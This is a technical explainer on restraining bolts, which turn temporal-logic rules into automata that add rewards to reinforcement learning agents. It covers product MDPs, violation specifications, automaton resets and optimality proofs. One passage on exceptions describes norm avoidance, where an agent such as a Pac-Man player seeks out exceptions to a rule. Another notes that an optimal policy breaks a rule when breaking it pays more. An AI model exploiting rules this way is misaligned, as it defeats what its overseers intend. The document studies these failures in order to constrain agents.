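# Restraining bolts and automaton-based constraints on reinforcement learning agents

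## What a restraining bolt is and the ideas it rests on

A restraining bolt is a separate component that makes a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward) conform to rules that someone other than the agent's builder may have written. The bolt has its own sensors and holds its rules as formulas in a temporal logic, which is used for statements about what happens over time. It acts on the agent only by adding to the agent's reward and giving it a signal that shows how far along each rule is.

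*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a service robot at a cocktail party. The robot knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are, and it can move, grasp an item and hand it over. It earns a reward for each completed delivery, so it learns to bring an item to some guest by the shortest path. The host then requires that every guest receive exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors receive no alcoholic drinks. The robot lacks the information to follow this rule because it cannot perceive ages and keeps no record of who has already had what. The host could have the robot rebuilt with better cameras and a memory for faces, or could leave its sensors alone and attach a restraining bolt, a device that already recognises the guests.

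### Where the idea comes from

Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi, all at Sapienza University of Rome, developed the mathematics of restraining bolts before they adopted the name. Their 2018 preprint, *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals*, uses the example of a robotic paddle in the arcade game Breakout. The paddle perceives its own position and the ball's movement but not the bricks, which the designer wants it to break from left to right. The preprint argues that giving the paddle extra memory is easy, but that tracking every brick might mean replacing a cheap depth camera with laser range-finders. It therefore leaves the bricks out of the agent's features and states the goal in a separate vocabulary.

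The 2019 paper, which the four presented at the planning conference ICAPS, keeps this separation but gives the second vocabulary to an authority that wants to restrain the agent. The name comes from Star Wars, whose official databank entry *Restraining Bolt* describes a small cylindrical device that owners fit to their droids to limit them to desired behaviours. The analogy is loose, because the fictional device restricts what a droid can do, whereas the paper's bolt leaves every action available and changes only the rewards.

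De Giacomo and colleagues pose a new problem, which is that the agent and the bolt describe the same world differently. They define a feature as any function from states of the world to values. The agent perceives one set of features and the bolt perceives another, and for simplicity the paper assumes that the two sets are disjoint. The classical approach in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that encodes facts in logic, would require "glue", an explicit theory of how the two sets relate. De Giacomo and colleagues do without this theory because the agent learns by acting in the world, where the two sets of features are already correlated. When the robot hands a beer to the person at table two, the robot's features register a delivery at table two and the bolt's features register alcohol in the hands of a minor. The robot can learn to stop doing this without anyone writing down that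 the guest at table two is fifteen. Because the agent and the bolt are separate, one bolt can also serve several agents, and one agent can learn under several bolts.

### The learning agent

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition. For the robot, one state might be "at the bar, empty-handed". The action "grasp the beer" then usually leads to "at the bar, holding a beer", and the transition that completes a delivery might carry a reward of 10. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The agent knows *S* and *A* at the start but has to learn the probabilities and rewards by acting.

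A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "at the bar and empty-handed, grasp the beer". The usual way to compare policies is to add up their discounted rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives *i* steps from now by γ^*i*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 that is five steps away counts for about 5.9. With γ = 0.999, the value used in the 2019 experiments, the same delivery counts for about 9 even when it is a hundred steps away. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from every state. If the robot has one drink and would earn 10 for delivering it to either of two guests, the optimal policy sends it to the nearer one. Every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which is largely why the model is convenient.

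Q-learning is the classic method for finding such a policy. The agent keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action, its current estimate of the discounted sum it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. After each step, which yields a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, it corrects the entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

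The maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for grasping the beer is 4, grasping it gives no reward, and the best entry in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 9 and the entry moves from 4 to 4.5. The table converges on the optimal values in the limit if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, which is the main condition given in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), and if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

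### Rules about what has happened

The bolt reads fluents, which are true-or-false features of the world, such as *alcohol* (the robot is handing over an alcoholic drink) or *minor* (the person receiving it is under age). An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here one party, and a trace is the finite sequence of fluent values it produces. The host's rules are statements about traces.

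Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf for short, is a language for such statements. It takes ordinary propositional logic and adds operators for time:

- ○φ ("next") means that φ holds at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. The formula ¬*serve* U *greet* describes a robot that serves nothing until it has greeted the host, and that does greet the host at some point.
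- ◇φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at some step, and □φ ("always") that it holds at every step from now to the end.

The alcohol rule becomes □¬(*alcohol* ∧ *minor*), which means that the robot never hands alcohol to a minor at any step. Computer scientists had long used the same operators on infinite traces, for programs that run forever, while the finite version suits tasks that end.

Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) extends LTLf with regular expressions, the repeating patterns familiar from text search. For example, LTLf cannot express "the robot serves an even number of drinks over the evening" using only the fluent *serve*. LDLf can, because a regular expression can describe servings that come in pairs, with any number of idle steps in between, repeated any number of times. According to *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and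 Vardi, 2013), the extra expressive power requires essentially no additional computation.

For every formula in either logic, there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and the bolt relies on this property. A DFA has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the fluent values just read. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. The alcohol rule needs only two states. The automaton starts in "clean", which is accepting, moves to "broken" the first time *alcohol* and *minor* are both true, and stays there. The rule that a certain guest gets exactly one drink takes three states, "none", "one" and "more", and only "one" is accepting. If the guest gets a drink at the second step and another at the fourth,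 this automaton passes through "none", "one", "one" and "more", and rejects the trace.

### Why history is a problem for the learner

A rule of this kind makes the reward depend on the past, which ordinary reinforcement learning cannot handle. Suppose the host gives the robot a reward of 10 for serving a guest's first drink and −10 for serving a second. The robot is at table three with a glass of juice. On some visits the guest has already had a drink and on others they haven't, but the robot's state is the same, so the Q-table has a single entry for "hand over the juice". Half the experiences pull that entry towards 10 and the other half towards −10. If the two cases are equally common, the entry stays near zero (ignoring later rewards), which is wrong for both. Longer training does not help, because a policy based only on the current state must do the same thing on both visits, even though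 the right action differs.

The technical name for such a problem is a non-Markovian reward decision process: the reward is a function of the whole sequence of states and actions so far. One could hand the agent that entire sequence, but the number of possible sequences explodes with their length. The automaton offers a far smaller summary. For the purposes of the one-drink rule, everything that has happened to the guest at table three comes down to "none", "one" or "more". Once the agent sees that label next to its own state, the Q-table has separate entries for the two visits, and they can settle at 10 and −10. (The combined process, whose states pair the agent's state with those of the automata, is the product MDP.)

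Reward machines are built on the same observation. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a finite state machine that changes state when high-level events occur in the environment and outputs the reward function to use at each step. In their simplest example, an office robot gets no reward for reaching the office until the machine has registered that the robot picked up coffee. Reward machines expose the structure of the reward to the agent so that it learns faster, whereas with a bolt only the authority has the formulas and fluents.

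### What passes between the bolt and the agent

One step of a restrained agent's life goes as follows.

1. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state.
2. The agent's sensors extract its own features from that state. The bolt's sensors extract the fluents from the same state.
3. The bolt advances each automaton by one transition and adds up the rewards attached to the formulas that the trace so far satisfies. (A special fluent, *Done*, lets the rule's author reserve a payment for the end of the episode.)
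4. The agent receives its own features and its usual task reward, and from the bolt it receives the current states of the automata and the extra reward. It updates its estimates and chooses the next action.

The agent never receives the fluents themselves. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) note in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, a short restatement of the idea, that the agent's builder only has to add one variable, such as an integer, to hold the encoded automaton state, and that the same variable works for any bolt. The bolt has no model of the agent or of how the world works, and its designer needs to know only the rough size of the task rewards in order to scale the bolt's own rewards.

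The automaton for the alcohol rule stays in "clean" until the rule is broken, whoever is standing in front of the robot, so its state doesn't show whether the next guest is a minor. The robot can learn to withhold the beer only if something else it perceives correlates with age. In the party experiment the guests sat at fixed, known places, which is the kind of regularity a learner can use. If the guests moved around, the same robot with the same bolt might fail.

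A restraining bolt rewards the agent for obeying a rule but does not force it to obey. The agent maximises the sum of task reward and bolt reward. If keeping the rule earns a bolt reward of 5, but breaking it allows extra deliveries worth 8, the optimal policy breaks the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance during training or strict compliance afterwards, because an authority can write any formula over any features, including one that no behaviour of the agent could satisfy ("You can't teach pigs to fly"). Formally checking that the optimal policy obeys the rule requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the fluents, which learning does not need.

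Later researchers have kept this architecture but changed the bolt's rewards. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, applied the bolt to social, ethical and legal norms and replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violation. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended that version to agents that use neural networks instead of a table.

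An automaton can constrain a learner in three ways. A restraining bolt changes the reward, using the automaton to determine when the agent gains or loses reward under a rule. A shield uses the automaton to identify actions that could lead to a violation, and removes or replaces them before the agent carries them out. A constrained MDP assigns a cost to violations, which an automaton can detect as they occur, and requires the agent to maximise its task reward while keeping the expected cost under a set limit.

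## Writing the rule as a formula and turning it into an automaton

Whoever writes a bolt starts with an English sentence and has to finish with a table that a program can consult at every step. Take "serve each guest at most one drink", which is slightly looser than the host's "exactly one". The bolt holds one formula per guest, and the fluent *serve* is true at the steps where the robot hands that guest a drink:

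□(*serve* → ¬○◇*serve*)

Here ○◇*serve* means that the guest gets a drink at some later step, so the formula rules out any drink that follows another.

### The one-drink automaton

One way to find the automaton is to ask, after each step, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This method is known as formula progression. At the start, the rest of the evening has to satisfy the whole formula, and a step without a drink leaves that unchanged. Once the guest has had a drink, the rest of the evening has to satisfy □¬*serve* (no more drinks). A second drink leaves the formula "false", which no continuation can satisfy. No other remainder ever comes up, so the automaton has three states:

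| Current state | Next state if *serve* is false | Next state if *serve* is true | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None served | None served | One served | Yes |
| One served | One served | Violated | Yes |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | No |

The automaton for "exactly one drink" has the same transitions and differs only in that "none served" does not accept.

Rule writers can usually start from an existing template. Declare, a language for the rules of business processes, provides a set of them, and *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) lists eighteen, with traces that satisfy and violate each. The one-drink rule is the AtMostOne template, "serve only after greeting the host" is Precedence, and "every order leads to a later delivery" is Response. Declare assumes that exactly one activity happens at each instant, but several of a bolt's fluents can be true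 at once, so a borrowed template needs to be checked before it is used in a bolt.

### Prohibitions and deadlines

A rule that forbids something fails permanently at the step where it is broken, whereas a rule that requires something starts out unfulfilled and may stay that way for hours without having failed. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) describes how to make this distinction by giving each state of the automaton one of four labels: currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. The label depends on whether the state accepts and on which kinds of state the automaton can still reach from it. In the one-drink automaton, "none served" and "one served" are currently satisfied, and "violated" is permanently violated.

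By contrast, the rule ◇*water* requires that a guest gets a glass of water at some point. Its automaton has two states. In "not yet" the rule is currently violated, and in "done" it is permanently satisfied. No state is permanently violated, because the robot can still bring the water while the party lasts. The rule fails only if the trace ends first. A bolt that penalises failure therefore has no step at which to apply the penalty, unless the rule's author uses the *Done* fluent or sets a deadline.

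Suppose the robot must bring a guest water once the guest arrives, and the deadline is the host's speech. The formula needs the "release" operator. φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the step at which φ first holds, or to the end of the trace if φ never does. The rule becomes □(*arrive* → *water* R ¬*speech*), and its automaton enters a permanently violated state if the speech begins before the water has come. If the host never gives the speech, the rule is satisfied even if the guest gets no water. A rule that requires water whether or not there is a speech can be written as □(*arrive* → (¬*speech* U *water*)), which also fails if the party ends before the water comes.

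### Describing obedience or describing violation

The formulas so far are compliance specifications, which are true while the robot obeys the rule. Negating one gives a violation specification, whose automaton has the same states and transitions but with the accepting and non-accepting states swapped. For the one-drink rule, the negation is ◇(*serve* ∧ ○◇*serve*), and the only accepting state in its automaton is "violated".

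The choice matters because the bolt gives its reward or penalty whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula. A reward attached to the compliance specification arrives at every step of the evening until a second drink, even when nobody is near the guest, whereas a penalty attached to the violation specification arrives only when the robot breaks the rule. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues chose violation specifications for their normative restraining bolt because steady rewards for compliance can lead an agent to prolong the episode. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed analysing "you ought to do this" as "if you don't, a sanction follows".

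An indirect encoding like this is unavoidable because temporal logic cannot express an obligation directly. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni give a short proof in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a formula *F* stood for "this is obligatory" and were true on exactly the traces that comply. Then ¬*F* would stand for "this is not obligatory", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it and should satisfy ¬*F*. A trace that complies with the obligation would then satisfy both *F* and ¬*F*, which is impossible. A formula can, however, pick out the traces that comply or the traces that don't.

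The 2024 paper gives violation formulas for three kinds of obligation. In the table, β is the condition that triggers the rule, α is what the rule requires and δ is the deadline.

| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: α holds whenever β does | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance: once β occurs, keep α true until δ | □(β → δ R α) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
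| Achievement: once β occurs, make α true before δ | □(β → α R ¬δ) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The maintenance formula requires α to hold up to and including the step when the deadline arrives. The achievement formula requires α to occur before that step, so water that arrives at the same step as the speech is late.

### Exceptions

Neufeld and colleagues tested their formulas on a merchant in a small grid world, who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market on the far side. One rule forbids the merchant from cutting wood unless it has none. The bolt assigns a reward of −100 to ◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract*) and +100 to ◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ ¬*has_wood*), so the two cancel when the merchant cuts wood while it has none. The trained merchant cut wood exactly once.

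The compensating reward should equal the penalty. If it were larger, the merchant would gain by using the permission, and if it were smaller, the merchant would still be penalized for the permitted act. An author can avoid having to match the two by writing the exception into the condition, here ◇(*at_tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ *has_wood*), and attaching a single penalty. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni call this approach possible but tedious, since the author has to foresee every exception when writing the rule.

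Either way, the formula represents whether the exception applies but not why. A merchant could drop its wood to regain the right to cut more, although the task reward in this game already discourages that by penalising unloading anywhere but the market. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls such behaviour norm avoidance and gives an example from the arcade game Pac-Man. The rule forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, except for an orange ghost beside it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so a reward-maximising agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz proposes estimating whether the agent's own action made the exception more likely and, if it did, counting the forbidden act against the agent. Changing the formula is not enough for this, because the agent has to learn separate value estimates for violations and for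 exceptions it brought about.

### Rules for when a rule is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a rule that applies only when another rule has been broken. In AIhub's driving example, a car should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, but if the one behind gets closer, the car should slow down to open up more space in front. The standard philosophical example is the "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to do it gently.

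The merchant's version concerns bandits. It should stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it should hand over its goods instead of fighting. The natural way to impose both rules is to join them:

□¬*danger* ∧ □(*danger* ∧ *attack* → *unload*)

In any trace that satisfies the first half, *danger* is never true, so the condition in the second half is never met and the second half holds automatically. The joined formula therefore accepts exactly the same traces as □¬*danger* alone, and the second rule has no effect. A bolt that used this formula would move to its violated state as soon as the merchant entered a dangerous area, and would stay there whether the merchant fought or handed over its goods.

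Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni worked out the merchant's best paths by hand. Under the joined formula, the merchant could not leave home, because every route crossed a dangerous area. When they dropped the first rule and kept the second, the best path went through both dangerous areas, because entering them no longer counted as a fault.

A restraining bolt avoids the problem by keeping the rules as separate formulas with separate penalties. The 2024 bolt gives a penalty of 5 for ◇*danger* and 120 for ◇(*danger* ∧ *attack* ∧ ¬*unload*). The total penalty is 0 for staying away, 5 for entering and handing over the goods, and 125 for entering and fighting. This matches the order of preference that the two rules were meant to express. The researchers set up the game so that the merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area, and the trained merchant unloaded its goods there. It then avoided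 the second area, even though the route through it offered more resources. The researchers found the two penalties by trial and error, and later work computes such weights.

### Starting again after a violation

The merchant avoided the second dangerous area only because of a further change to the automaton. A violation formula begins with ◇, so once it becomes true it stays true. After the first dangerous area, the automaton would remain in its violated state and the bolt would charge the merchant at every later step, wherever it went. Avoiding the second area would save nothing. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, and the kind of obligation determines where it goes:

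- After a breach of an immediate or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its start state. A robot that missed the speech deadline pays once, and pays again only if another guest arrives and another deadline passes.
- After a breach of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before. The obligation is still in force, so every further step of non-compliance brings another penalty.

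The one-drink rule shows why this matters. If the automaton returned to "none served" after the second drink, the third would count as a first and go unpunished. If it returns to "one served", the bolt penalizes every drink after the first, which is presumably what the host wants. The rule therefore needs the maintenance kind of reset, although it has no deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later wrote the resets into the transition function of the product MDP in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, making them part of the formal definition.

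### Why some rules must mention actions

The original bolt takes only features of the world as input, but many rules concern what the agent does. For example, a rule may allow driving and drinking separately but forbid drinking while driving. If the bolt's only input is the state "driving", it cannot distinguish a driver who takes a drink from one who doesn't.

One workaround is to describe the action by its effect. In an earlier version of the merchant game, cutting down a tree leaves wood in the same cell, so Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni described cutting as "at a tree now, at wood in the next step". But this description also fits a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already contains wood, so the rule forbids that walk too. The 2024 bolt instead adds the name of the agent's action to the fluents that the automaton reads at each step, which is why *extract* and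 *unload* can appear in the formulas above. This makes the bolt less independent of the agent than the original was, because its author has to know what the agent's actions are called.

### How large the automata get

De Giacomo and colleagues note that the automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. The standard translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, and then makes it deterministic. Each step can increase the automaton's size exponentially, so a formula of length *n* can lead to something like 2^(2^*n*) states, or more than four billion when *n* = 5.

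Ordinary rules need far fewer states than this bound allows. "At most *k* drinks" needs only *k* + 2. The automaton grows large when it has to keep track of many separate facts. For example, to check the rule "The robot served a drink at the tenth step from the end", the automaton has to record whether the robot served a drink at each of the last ten steps, because any step could be the last. This takes 2^10 = 1,024 states.

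For a bolt, the number of rules is usually the greater burden, because the product MDP needs a state for every combination of automaton states. Ten guests with one three-state automaton each give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. A robot with 100 states would then have 5,904,900, although it may never reach many of them. If each automaton resets as soon as it reaches "violated", the agent sees only two states per automaton, and the number of combinations falls to 1,024. That number still grows exponentially with the number of rules, which is why Neufeld and colleagues turned to neural networks in 2026. Their network has one input for each state of each automaton, so ten three-state automata add thirty inputs instead of multiplying the rows of a table.

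### Tools and common mistakes

Software can do the translation. The open-source library Spot was built for infinite traces, but its *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* explains how to use it for finite ones. The user adds a proposition *alive* that is true at first and eventually becomes false for good, and requires the formula to hold while *alive* is true. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) reports that the library now supports LTLf and DFAs directly. Its tool ltlfsynt uses formula progression, as in the one-drink example. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes how the tool computes all the possible remainders of a formula together rather than separately for each combination of fluent values. For rules in Declare, Di Ciccio and Montali point to the toolkits MINERful and RuM.

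A translator cannot check whether a formula means what its author intended. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), an earlier study of how people misread temporal logic, also stresses this danger. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers from students and researchers over three years. At a symposium on finite-trace logics, about a third of the formulas that attendees wrote were wrong. Students on a course that taught LTLf got 21% wrong in one year and 25% in the next. The comparison is loose because the questions varied and the attendees had no refresher, but experts evidently make these mistakes too.

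Several of the errors in their catalogue would make a bolt enforce the wrong rule. One is leaving out □, as in the formula *alcohol* → ¬*minor*, which looks like the alcohol rule but constrains only the first step of the party. Another is forgetting that "until" requires its second part to happen.

Mistakes about the end of the trace are specific to LTLf. ○φ is false at the last step because there is no next step, so "not next φ" and "next not φ" are no longer equivalent. Suppose the author writes the one-drink rule as □(*serve* → ○□¬*serve*), which seems equivalent to the original. This version requires another step after a drink is served, but the bolt evaluates the trace only up to the current step, so the formula is false at the moment of serving. If the author attaches a penalty to the formula's negation, the bolt penalizes the robot for the guest's first drink. The mistake is visible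 in the automaton, which has four states instead of three. Replacing ○ with "weak next", written ●, fixes it, because ●φ is true at the last step for any φ.

The formula □◇*check* is also easy to misread. On an infinite trace it means that the robot keeps coming back to check on the guests, but on a finite trace it requires only that the robot check on them at the last step.

The 2019 paper on restraining bolts contains an error in one of its formulas. One experiment uses Sapientino, a children's game in which a robot visits coloured cells, three of each colour, and the rule is to visit at least two cells of each colour. The last part of the printed formula requires only that, for at least one of the three cells, any visit to it be followed by a visit to another cell of that colour. A cell the robot never visits meets this condition trivially, so a single visit is enough. The trained robot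 did visit two cells of each colour, so the error may be confined to the printed formula. Running a trace with only one visit through the automaton would have exposed it.

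## Connecting the automaton to the agent, and what the optimality result says

A bolt's automata are easy to connect to an agent, which only needs to see the automaton states and receive the bolt's rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues proved in 2019 that ordinary reinforcement learning can then find an optimal policy. That policy maximizes the sum of the task reward and the bolt's reward, so it may still break the rule.

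### The formal problem

The agent has an MDP with states *S*, actions *A* and a task reward. The bolt has a set *L* of fluent configurations and a set of pairs (φᵢ, *r*ᵢ), each a formula with its reward. A configuration ℓ assigns true or false to every fluent, so a bolt with the three fluents *serve*, *alcohol* and *minor* has eight configurations. After each step, the bolt gives the agent the sum of *r*ᵢ over all the formulas that the trace so far satisfies. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* had already described the same pairs and the same sum for formulas about the past.

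A solution is a policy with the highest expected sum of task and bolt rewards. Since an agent could in principle keep a log of everything it has observed, the definition allows policies that depend on the whole history of agent states and automaton states:

(*Q*₁ × … × *Q*ₘ × *S*)* → *A*

Here *Q*ᵢ is the set of states of the automaton for φᵢ, and the star stands for sequences of any length. The fluents do not appear, so the agent may use them only through their effect on the automata.

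Connecting the agent to the bolt requires assuming that the next agent state and the next fluent configuration jointly depend only on the current agent state, the current configuration and the action. De Giacomo and colleagues call this assumption loose, because one can keep adding fluents to *L* until it holds. Neither the agent nor the bolt needs access to the transition probabilities.

### Building the product

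The construction is easiest to follow when the automata can read everything they need from the agent's own state *s*. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, worked out this case, and the bolt paper builds on it. The product MDP has the same actions as the original and the following parts:

- **States.** A state is a list (*q*₁, …, *q*ₘ, *s*) that gives the current state of each automaton and the agent's own state.
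- **Transitions.** Action *a* leads from (*q*₁, …, *q*ₘ, *s*) to (*q*′₁, …, *q*′ₘ, *s*′) with the original probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, provided that each *q*′ᵢ is the state that automaton *i* enters on reading the step. Otherwise the probability is zero.
- **Reward.** The agent gets its task reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, plus *r*ᵢ for every automaton *i* that is now in an accepting state. For a violation specification, *r*ᵢ is negative.

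Published versions differ in which state the automaton reads at each step. In the 2018 construction, each automaton reads the state the agent is leaving, while in the 2019 construction it reads the state the agent is entering. The normative bolt of 2024 uses the state the agent is leaving together with the action, and in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues returned to using the state being entered. The choice shifts every bolt reward by one step, and an automaton that reads only the states being entered never reads the fluents of the first state. Anyone who combines code from two of these papers has to check which convention each one uses.

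The agent learns as if it were in the product, with the automaton states as extra features, so nobody has to construct the product explicitly. The agent also isn't told how the automata change state, so it has to learn from experience that serving a drink changes the label from "none" to "one", just as it learns where the bar is.

### One drink in three steps

Suppose the robot stands beside a single guest for three steps and at each step either serves a drink or waits. Its own state never changes, and it has no clock. It receives a reward of 1 for every drink it serves and a one-time penalty of 5 for serving the second. There is no discounting.

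The word "once" requires some care. A penalty attached to ◇(*serve* ∧ ○◇*serve*) would recur at every later step unless the bolt reset the automaton. Brafman and colleagues give an LDLf formula that is true only at the first step where some goal holds, and their pattern extends to the second drink:

⟨(¬*serve*)*; *serve*; (¬*serve*)*; *serve*⟩*end*

The expression in angle brackets describes any number of idle steps, a drink, any number of idle steps and another drink, and *end* requires the trace to stop there. The automaton has four states: "none", "one", "second" (the only accepting state) and "later". With −5 attached to the formula, the product looks like this:

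| Automaton state | If the robot waits | If the robot serves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, stays in "none" | 1, moves to "one" |
| One | 0, stays in "one" | 1 − 5 = −4, moves to "second" |
| Second | 0, moves to "later" | 1, moves to "later" |
| Later | 0, stays in "later" | 1, stays in "later" |

A robot that cannot see the automaton state is in the same situation at every step, so a deterministic policy has to make it do the same thing three times. Always waiting earns 0 and always serving earns 3 − 5 = −2, which makes 0 the best it can do. (Randomising helps a little. If the robot serves with probability 0.11 at each step, it earns about 0.16 on average.)

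A robot that sees the automaton state can serve in "none" and wait in "one". It earns a reward of 1, and no policy earns more, because serving two drinks yields −3 and serving three yields −2.

### Why the product is equivalent to the original problem

The example has one guest and three steps, so its optimal policy is easy to find by hand. The general argument goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996). *Rewarding Behaviors* notes that it is often difficult to design by hand a state that holds the right amount of history, and it gives an algorithm that constructs such a state automatically for rewards written in temporal logic.

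They also defined what it means for the enlarged MDP to be equivalent to the original process. Each state of the enlarged MDP is a copy of some original state with a record of the past attached, and three conditions have to hold:

1. Every original state has a designated copy to start from.
2. Whenever an action can lead from *s*₁ to *s*₂ in the original, every copy of *s*₁ has exactly one successor that is a copy of *s*₂, and the probability is the same.
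3. Matching histories earn the same rewards.

Brafman and colleagues proved that the product meets these conditions. The second holds because the automata are deterministic, so their current states and what happens next determine each automaton's next state. Every history of the original process therefore corresponds to exactly one history of the product. The third holds because automaton *i* is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies φᵢ, which is also when the original process gives the reward *r*ᵢ.

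A policy for the product then translates into a policy for the original. At each step, the agent runs the automata over the history so far and takes the action that the product policy prescribes for the current state of the original process and the states the automata end in. The two policies earn the same rewards, and Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove showed that if the product policy is optimal, so is its translation. Since the product is an ordinary MDP, it has an optimal policy that depends only on its current state. The agent can therefore store the current automaton states instead of the full history.

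The 1996 algorithm used formulas about the past, such as "someone asked for coffee earlier, and now there is coffee". Brafman and colleagues replaced these with LDLf. Their version also makes it easy to add a rule, because the new automaton becomes one more entry in the list and the others stay as they are. If each automaton is as small as possible, no two combinations of automaton states are interchangeable, so merging states cannot shrink the product further. (This assumes that each formula keeps its own reward. Some combinations may still be unreachable, and one can leave those out.)

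### Removing the fluents

This construction does not apply directly to a restraining bolt, because the bolt's automata read fluents that are missing from the agent's state. De Giacomo and colleagues resolve this with two lemmas and a theorem.

Lemma 4 puts both views of the world into a single process, whose states are pairs (*s*, ℓ) of an agent state and a fluent configuration. To treat all rewards alike, the proof even turns the task reward into formulas. For every possible transition from *s* to *s*′ under action *a*, it adds the formula

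◇(*s* ∧ *a* ∧ ○(*Last* ∧ *s*′))

where *Last* is true only at the final step. The formula holds if the trace so far has just ended with that transition, and its reward is whatever the task pays for it. This creates an enormous number of formulas, but they exist only on paper and disappear at the next stage. By the lemma, the bolt problem is the same as learning in this combined process, provided one considers only policies that use the fluents through the automata.

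Lemma 5 applies the product construction to the combined process, which gives states of the form (*q*, *s*, ℓ), where *q* is the whole list of automaton states. The task reward is again a number added at each step. The lemma also restricts the policies from those that depend on the whole history of *q* and *s* to those that depend only on their current values. De Giacomo and colleagues say this loses no generality. That would be right in an ordinary MDP, but here the policy has no access to ℓ, and an agent that cannot observe part of the state can often do better by remembering the past. The restriction is therefore safe only if ℓ does not affect what the agent can expect, which the proof of Theorem 6 is meant to establish.

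That proof starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

*v*(*q*, *s*, ℓ) = Σ *P*(*q*′, *s*′, ℓ′ | *q*, *s*, ℓ, *a*) [ *R*(*q*, *s*, *a*, *q*′, *s*′) + γ *v*(*q*′, *s*′, ℓ′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and *a* is the action the policy chooses. The reward depends on the automata and the agent's states but not on ℓ, so the current fluents can affect the value only through the probability *P*. De Giacomo and colleagues then also remove ℓ from *P*, arguing that *q*′ can be computed from *q* and ℓ′ alone.

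This is true of *q*′, but *P* is also the probability of *s*′ and ℓ′. We can remove ℓ only if the current fluents give no further information about the agent's next state or the next fluents, given *q*, *s* and *a*. This is an independence assumption about the world, and the automata cannot guarantee it. It holds in the one-drink example because *serve* is true at a step exactly when the robot has just chosen to serve. It can fail when the bolt's fluents include a lasting fact that the agent does not observe, such as a guest's age.

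If the assumption holds, ℓ drops out of the equation, and summing over ℓ′ leaves the Bellman equation of a smaller MDP whose states are (*q*, *s*). By Theorem 6, the bolt problem therefore reduces to reinforcement learning on this smaller MDP, and an optimal policy there is optimal for the agent with its bolt. In their 2020 restatement, De Giacomo and colleagues condense the method to computing an automaton for every formula and running reinforcement learning on the automaton states and agent states together.

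The normative bolt avoids the independence assumption in a different way. Neufeld and colleagues use a labelling function to compute the fluents from the agent's state, and add the agent's action. The agent can therefore observe everything the automata read, so optimality follows as a corollary of the 2018 equivalence. But this approach gives up the separation that motivated the original bolt. It would not work for the party robot, whose state does not determine a guest's age. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggested that a separate technique such as object detection could supply the labels.

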